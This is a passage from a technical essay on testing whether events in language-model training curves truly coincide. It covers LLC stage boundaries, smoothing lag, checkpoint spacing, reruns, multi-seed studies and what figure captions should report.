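Hoogland and colleagues trained five models in each setting, with different starting weights and batch orders. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. These repeated runs give better support than a single run, even for the small final rise in LR5. If random error were equally likely to make the LLC rise or fall, five independent runs would all show a rise only about 3% of the time.

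The language runs are less consistent late in training. In three of the five, the procedure divided LM5 into further stages. Differences between the models could cause this, but noisy estimates, a nearly flat curve and closely spaced checkpoints on a logarithmic scale would have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues also found variation earlier in training when they trained three more language models in the same way. Some runs had no LM3 stage because the LLC of the whole model never fell. But in every run, the LLCs of most heads that learn common token sequences began to fall after LM2. The change in these heads may therefore be more consistent than the small dip in the whole model's LLC, which disappears if other parts of the network become more complex at the same time.

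The one-layer language model learned bigrams, began to use positions and started to improve on common sequences at step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model. But its LLC appears to fall between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is its second boundary instead of its first. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely.

Both models therefore have a boundary at step 900, but the LLC approaches it differently in each. In the two-layer model, the LLC rises, pauses and rises again, while in the one-layer model it reaches a trough. You can't tell what a network is learning from the direction of the LLC's change alone, and matching the models' stages by number would pair different events. The two models were also trained on the same kind of text, with the same vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues think this small vocabulary may make the plateau at step 900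 more prominent, because individual bigrams are much less frequent with a larger one.

### Other measures of the loss surface

A boundary is more convincing if a different measurement also detects it. Wang and colleagues calculated the language model's Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all weights. It detected the transitions at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500, and it kept rising after step 17,000, when the LLC had nearly levelled off. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is less likely to come from a shared error.

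In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss. The curvature turned from falling to rising at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000, but measures of curvature missed the other three boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues see the missed boundaries as a reason to prefer the LLC, since curvature can't distinguish some kinds of degeneracy. They may be right, but the boundary at step 320,000 still has less independent support than the others.

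### How LM3 moved without a new training run

When Wang and colleagues went back to the saved language model and measured its LLC on many kinds of text, a stage boundary moved although the network was the same. For several datasets, including simple stories, human languages and computer code, the LLC's fall in LM3 flattened out. For the others, the fall ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500.

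The start of the stage therefore moved by 1,000 steps and the end by 500, which is large for a stage that originally lasted 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues think the sampling settings are a more likely cause than the datasets. They point to a slight increase in nβ, from 23 to 30. (The table of settings in Hoogland and colleagues gives the original value as 21.7.)

If nβ only multiplied the estimates, it would stretch the curve vertically and leave every peak and trough in place. But it also affects which weights the sampler visits. Suppose the loss rises as ax²/2 in some direction, where x is the distance from the checkpoint and a is the curvature. After a long enough run, the sampler would estimate that direction's contribution to the LLC as

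½ × a/(a + γ/(nβ))

instead of the correct ½. The estimate is nearly right for steep directions but too low for shallow ones, and the size of the error depends on the ratio γ/(nβ).

The later study also raised γ from 100 to 200, so the ratio rose from 4.6 to 6.7. This lowers a direction's estimated contribution by 2% if its curvature is 100 and by 18% if its curvature is 5. Because training changes the mix of steep and shallow directions, the two settings produce curves of different shapes, and their turning points can fall at different steps.

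This makes the explanation plausible, but it also suggests that the change in γ may matter as much as the change in nβ. Raising nβ alone would have lowered the ratio to 3.3. The later study also used 4 chains per estimate instead of 20. If the chains are independent, this makes the random error about 2.2 times as large, which could hide part of a fall as small as 1.57. The data may also have some effect, because on scientific abstracts the fall was especially large and continued further into LM4.

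Step 900 is the best supported of the language model's boundaries. The one-layer model has a boundary at the same checkpoint, the Hessian trace also shows a transition there, and several changes in behaviour coincide with it. The peak at step 6,500 has the least support, even though it doesn't depend on the choice between t and ln t. It relies on a small fall in the LLC that is missing from some runs and moves when researchers change how they measure the LLC.

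All these comparisons use completed runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the current evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. It adds that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition. The procedure for finding boundaries can't predict one on its own, because nobody can identify step 6,500 as a peak until the LLC falls after it.

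## How to test whether an alignment is real

The boundary at step 900 is convincing because it also appears in a second model and under a second measurement. An analyst can similarly test whether any two events are simultaneous by changing one choice at a time and checking whether their dates move. The table lists six tests, from least to most demanding, and shows how each performs on the example run.

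| Test | Artefact it can detect | Does it recover the 300 steps between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the raw points and mark the checkpoints | Dropped points, lines drawn across gaps, events that rest on one reading | Yes, from the full log |
| Vary the smoothing and extrapolate to none | Lag, false early rises | Yes, if the smoothing is light |
| Date events as intervals | An order or gap finer than the data allow | Only as a range |
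| Redraw on linear and log axes | Crowded events, false transitions | No |
| Thin or shift the checkpoint grid | Matches and gaps that depend on the grid | Only on average |
| Retrain and save densely | Gaps hidden between checkpoints | Yes, to within the new spacing |

### Raw points and lighter smoothing

Plotting every reading as a dot takes a few minutes and often shows whether two events really coincide. If we plot only steps 7,000 to 9,000 of the example run from its full log, A's peak and B's jump are clearly separate, 120 pixels apart on an 800-pixel axis.

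Dots also show how many readings an event depends on. *The Ignition Index* reports an abrupt change in Pythia-410M at step 256, where the average of its index rises by 67%, from about 40 to 66. But from step 4,000 until shortly before the end of training, the index stays near 10 to 30, lower than before the change. The higher average therefore depends on three or four checkpoints between steps 256 and 2,000, and the paper describes the value at step 1,000 as a likely curve-fitting error. The index may have risen temporarily, but a reader who saw only the two averages would think it stayed high.

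If the raw curve is too noisy to date the events from, the analyst can smooth it at several settings, plot each event's date against the mean lag in steps, and extend the line back to zero lag. The next table shows the results for the example run with pairs of EMA settings, where A is dated at its peak and B at half its height.

| Values of β | A, extrapolated | B, extrapolated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
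| 0.98 and 0.99 | 8,151 | 8,307 | 156 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 8,035 | 8,297 | 262 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 8,008 | 8,306 | 298 |

Extrapolating from any two smoothing settings gives nearly the right date for B, because B's delay is proportional to the lag. A straight line through the heavy settings misses A's true peak by about 150 steps, because A's delay is not proportional to the lag. If the dates don't lie on a line, only the lightest settings are useful. Those settings also leave the most noise (a third of it at β = 0.8), so the extrapolated date is still uncertain.

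The same method reveals a false early rise. With a Gaussian kernel, B reaches 10% of its height at step 8,170 when the bandwidth is 100 and at step 8,040 when it is 200. Extrapolating linearly to a bandwidth of zero gives step 8,300, where the jump occurs.

### Intervals, axes and thinner grids

Giving each event a range of steps instead of a single step is easy and often changes the conclusion. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, A is highest at the 8,000-step checkpoint, so its peak lies between 7,000 and 9,000. B's jump lies between 8,000 and 9,000. B could therefore have come up to 1,000 steps before A or up to 2,000 steps after it. That range includes both the true gap and zero.

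Widely spaced checkpoints can show which of two events came first without showing how far apart they were. *The Ignition Index* reports a change at step 256, nearly an order of magnitude before induction heads form at about step 2,000. The neighbouring checkpoints it measured are at steps 128 and 512, so the change happened somewhere between them. If induction heads formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, they formed after the change, at a step number roughly 2 to 16 times as high.

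Redrawing a plot with a linear step axis instead of a logarithmic one, or the reverse, shows whether two events look close only because of the axis, and whether a transition disappears when steps are evenly spaced. It can't measure the gap between A and B, which are less than 5 pixels apart on either axis when the plot shows the whole run. The analyst should calculate the step at which each event occurs from the data. If an event is defined by its slope, the analyst should do this with both the slope per step and the slope per unit of ln t.

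Thinning is useful when measurements were recorded more often than they appear in the plot that suggested the alignment. Suppose both curves in the example run were recorded every 100 steps. Keeping every tenth measurement gives ten different 1,000-step grids, depending on where we start. If we date A by its highest reading and B by the middle of its interval, B comes 500 steps before A on two of the grids and 500 steps after it on the other eight. On average, B comes 300 steps after A, which is the true gap, although no single grid shows it.

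If checkpoints exist only every 1,000 steps, thinning them can only merge intervals, so two changes that share an interval will still share one. They could therefore pass this test and still be almost 1,000 steps apart.

### Training again with more checkpoints

When the gap lies inside a checkpoint interval, someone has to train through that interval again, which may not take long. To separate A and B, we could restart the example run from step 7,000 and train to step 9,000, saving every 50 steps, which is 4% of the original training. A's highest reading would be at step 8,000 and B would first be high at step 8,300, so B would come between 200 and 350 steps after A.

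The new steps fill the gap in the old run only if they exactly repeat the original steps. This requires the saved weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that calculates each weight update), the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a strict check for small transformers trained on modular addition. Before measuring anything, Truong continued training twice from the same seed at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and required the two copies to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and raw outputs. Matching accuracy was not enough, because two runs that have diverged can still have the same rounded accuracy.

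If a rerun doesn't exactly repeat the original run, its checkpoints show when events happened in a different run, as with the dense rerun of Pythia-160M. The rerun still helps to show whether two events usually happen together, as long as the analyst dates both events in it instead of taking one date from each run.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes training one configuration repeatedly, saving every 50 steps in one run, every 100 in the next, and so on up to every 1,000. All these steps are multiples of 50, so the 50-step run already covers every step saved in the others. If the aim is only to locate an event, a second run saved at steps 25, 75, 125 and so on would add more.

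### Simulating the whole plot

Each of these tests changes one choice, but the choices also interact. A simulation can test all of them together by using invented curves whose true dates are known:

1. Write down the rule that dates each event and the largest gap that will count as aligned.
2. Invent two curves with events about as high and wide as the real ones, a known number of steps apart.
3. Estimate the noise from the raw readings, including how strongly neighbouring readings resemble each other, and add fresh noise of the same kind.
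4. Record the curves at the same logging steps and checkpoints as the real run, moving the pair of events to a slightly different position each time.
5. Thin and smooth them with the same software, in the same order.
6. Date the events with the rule from the first step and note whether they look aligned.

An analyst can estimate the false-alarm rate by giving the second event a random date in each of 1,000 trials and counting the share of trials in which the two events look aligned. This takes little computation. It is best to draw the dates from events in other curves or training runs, because real events often cluster early in training. An analyst who found the match by comparing ten curves should generate ten unrelated curves in each trial and use the best match among them.

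The analyst can find the smallest gap the plot can resolve by trying a series of true gaps between events instead of keeping the gap fixed. Above that smallest gap, events look aligned in no more than, say, 5% of runs.

For the example run, we can calculate the results without noise, which is also a good way to check simulation code. We count two events as aligned if their dates are at most 100 steps apart, which is 2 pixels on a plot 1,000 pixels wide. We assume that unrelated events are equally likely to fall anywhere in the run and that the checkpoint grid has a random position.

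| How the plot was made | True gap of 0 looks aligned | True gap of 300 looks aligned | Unrelated events look aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, no smoothing | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Full log, EMA with β = 0.99 on both curves | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Full log, EMA with β = 0.99 on A only | 0% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 50% | 20% | 2% |

The third plot shows A and B as aligned when B actually comes 190 to 390 steps after A, and it puts B first when the two events are simultaneous. Checking only the false-alarm rate would miss this error and make the plot look reliable. In the second plot, A and B would look aligned only if B actually came about 390 steps before A. The smallest gap a plot can resolve is about 100 steps for the unsmoothed log and 450 steps for the checkpoints.

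Noise widens these figures. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and both curves are smoothed with a Gaussian kernel with h = 100, the apparent gap varies by about 39 steps around the true one. A true gap of 300 steps would then appear as 225 to 375 steps in 95% of simulated runs, and the smallest resolvable gap would be about 165 steps. The full log is therefore enough to separate A from B, even though the noise's standard deviation is half the bump's height.

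Truong used both kinds of control for a related question, whether internal measurements could help match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike to a disturbance in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that loss and weight size did not explain, 30% of the shuffled placebo versions did as well or better. Truong also added an artificial signal of known strength, and the test detected it only when it was much stronger than the one measured in the real data. Truong takes this as evidence that the test was not too insensitive, but it seems the test could have missed a weak signal.

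### What a change of axis can rule out

Chen and colleagues applied one of these tests to BERT by replacing the step number with the size of the weights (‖w_t‖), the distance from the starting weights (‖w_t − w_0‖) or the length of the path so far (Σ ‖w_i − w_{i−1}‖), where w_t is the list of all weights at step t and the bars denote Euclidean length. The transitions stayed abrupt, which makes larger updates an unlikely cause. This held for three random seeds and for the curves of the loss, the measure of grammar-following attention heads and the grammar score.

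However, Chen and colleagues could add up only the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints, so their path length mostly misses back-and-forth movement between them. If 1,000 updates of equal size pointed in random directions, the straight line from start to finish would be only about a thirtieth as long as the path. The redrawn plots are therefore strong evidence against larger updates in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence against a burst of movement that largely cancelled out.

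The test also can't show whether two transitions were simultaneous. Every version of the plot uses the same checkpoints, and path length only increases, so a new axis changes the spacing between checkpoints without adding measurements between them. If two abilities changed in the same interval, they will appear to change together on any such axis.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the model could predict a hidden word from text excerpts of different lengths. In the normal runs, performance appeared to improve at every length at once. When they suppressed the grammar-following heads, it improved first for the longest excerpts, then for progressively shorter ones. They acknowledge that the normal runs may seem to show one large breakthrough, rather than a series of small ones, because the transition comes later in training, when they saved checkpoints less often.

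They also replaced accuracy on the vertical axis with scores that have no threshold, such as the probability of the correct sentence relative to the incorrect one, and the transitions remained.

Chen and colleagues' best evidence that the two main events are connected came from changing when one of them happened. They suppressed the heads for different lengths of time, which changed when the heads developed, and the grammatical ability consistently appeared afterwards. If the two events were unrelated, changing the timing of one would not be expected to change the timing of the other. Chen and colleagues point out that the suppression might also have affected something closely related to these heads, but the result doesn't depend on separating two nearly simultaneous changes.

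### Ten runs on one grid

Repeating a run with a new random seed seems like an obvious test of a coincidence. The largest public resource for this is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 45 extra Pythia runs. It adds nine seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for ten runs per size including the original. Each seed changes the starting weights and the composition of the batches, but every run has 154 checkpoints at the same steps.

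Ten runs can therefore all replicate a false coincidence. Suppose two lasting changes happen at about steps 2,300 and 2,600, and different seeds move the pair earlier or later with a standard deviation of 100 steps. Both changes almost always fall between the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000, so there is a 99% chance that all ten runs show them together, even though they are 300 steps apart.

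If two changes were 300 steps apart and each of ten runs saved checkpoints on its own randomly shifted 1,000-step grid, there would be only a 3% chance that none of the runs had a checkpoint between the changes. The share of runs with a checkpoint between them would also give an estimate of the gap. Three runs in ten would suggest about 300 steps, with a standard error of about 145 steps. Anyone planning new runs could stagger the checkpoints this way without saving more of them.

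Natural variation between seeds can also reveal that two changes happen at different steps, if it is large enough. With a standard deviation of 300 steps instead of 100, all ten runs on the shared grid would show the two changes together only about 9% of the time. But early events may vary too little. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, based on properties of the weights. In the 160M models, the first change of state comes at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of zero. The zero means only that the change fell in the same interval between checkpoints in every run. If the true dates were centred in that interval with a standard deviation of 200 steps, all ten would still fall within it in 88% of such sets of runs.

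Measuring only some of the checkpoints leaves wider gaps between measurements, in the same places for every run. For their accuracy tests, van der Wal and colleagues used steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000th step. Accuracy starts to improve around step 1,000 across sizes and seeds, and they note that this agrees with the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. But the measurements on either side, at steps 512 and 3,000, correspond to 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so agreement across fifty runs doesn't show that the two events happen together.

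Chen and colleagues looked at five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models. The grammar-following heads and the grammar score both seem to rise within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show when the heads developed or to reveal a clear break in the grammar score.

Moving to another family of models may not help either. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), many of OLMo-2's later public checkpoints fall at the same steps as Pythia's, even though the models differ in architecture, data and optimizer. SmolLM3, another open model, has a checkpoint only every 40,000 steps. A set of GPT-2 models from Stanford, which *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also analyses, is a better choice for events after step 2,000. These models have a checkpoint every 100 steps from step 2,000 to step 20,000.

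### What extra seeds do test

Extra seeds show whether an event happens in most runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden rises in the loss in only two of the ten 410M runs, those with seeds 3 and 4. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares one run of each size on the shared grid and uses seed 3 throughout, so its 410M model is one of the two unstable ones. Repeating the analysis with a second seed would show which of its 410M results depend on this run.

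With several seeds, an analyst can also check whether the timing of two events varies together. If A comes unusually late in some runs and B is late in the same runs, something probably connects them. To test this, the analyst can pair A from one run with B from another. Ten runs give 90 such mismatched pairs. If the gap between A and B varies no more across these pairs than it does within runs, the two events may just usually happen at similar steps. The later changes of state in the 160M models suit this test because their timing varies by 800 to 1,600 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the early changes may be too consistent to reveal a connection, and suggest interventions during training.

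Events that move together across runs may still have a shared cause. The extra 160M runs include three in which only the data changed and three in which only the starting weights did, so a researcher can see which of the two changes when an event happens. None of the seeds changes the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the updates are. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of linguistic information change fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate stops rising. If the end of that rise also caused other events, they would coincide with this peak in every run, and the alignment would be real even though the schedule caused it.

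The analyst should date the events in each run before averaging the runs. Suppose B always jumps exactly 300 steps after A peaks, but the timing of the pair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 500 steps. Averaging many such runs has the same effect as smoothing with a Gaussian kernel with h = 500. The average of A has a low peak at step 8,000, while the average of B reaches 10% of its height at about step 7,660. B therefore appears to start rising before A peaks, although this happens in none of the runs.

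If we plot the median across runs, as van der Wal and colleagues do for accuracy, B still jumps sharply, because at any step more than half of the runs are on the same side of the jump. A's median reaches only about a quarter of the bump's true height, because at any step most runs are not near their peak. A plot of medians can therefore show a lasting change clearly but almost hide a brief one that happens in every run.

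### What a figure caption should state

Readers can repeat most of these checks if the caption, or a note it refers to, gives the following details:

- the logging interval of each curve and any thinning
- the full list of checkpoints measured
- the smoothing method, its weight or bandwidth with the unit, and the curves it applies to
- whether the axis is linear or logarithmic, and whether it counts steps or tokens
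- the rule that dates each event, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the curves
- the interval in which each event could have happened
- the number of runs, and whether a line shows one run, a mean or a median

Listing a study's checkpoints takes little space. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* lists all 19 of its steps in one sentence and notes that there is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512. Readers can then see which events the study could not have separated.

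For the example run, with B measured only at checkpoints, a complete caption might read:

*Curve A comes from the training log (every 10 steps, no thinning) and curve B from checkpoints every 100 steps. Dots are raw readings. The line through A is a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 50 steps; B is not smoothed. Linear axis, in training steps. A is dated by its highest raw reading (7,990–8,010) and B by its first reading above half height (8,200–8,300), both rules fixed in advance. B follows A by 190 to 310 steps. One run.*

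With noisy readings, the interval for A would also have to include the spread of dates from simulated copies of the curve.
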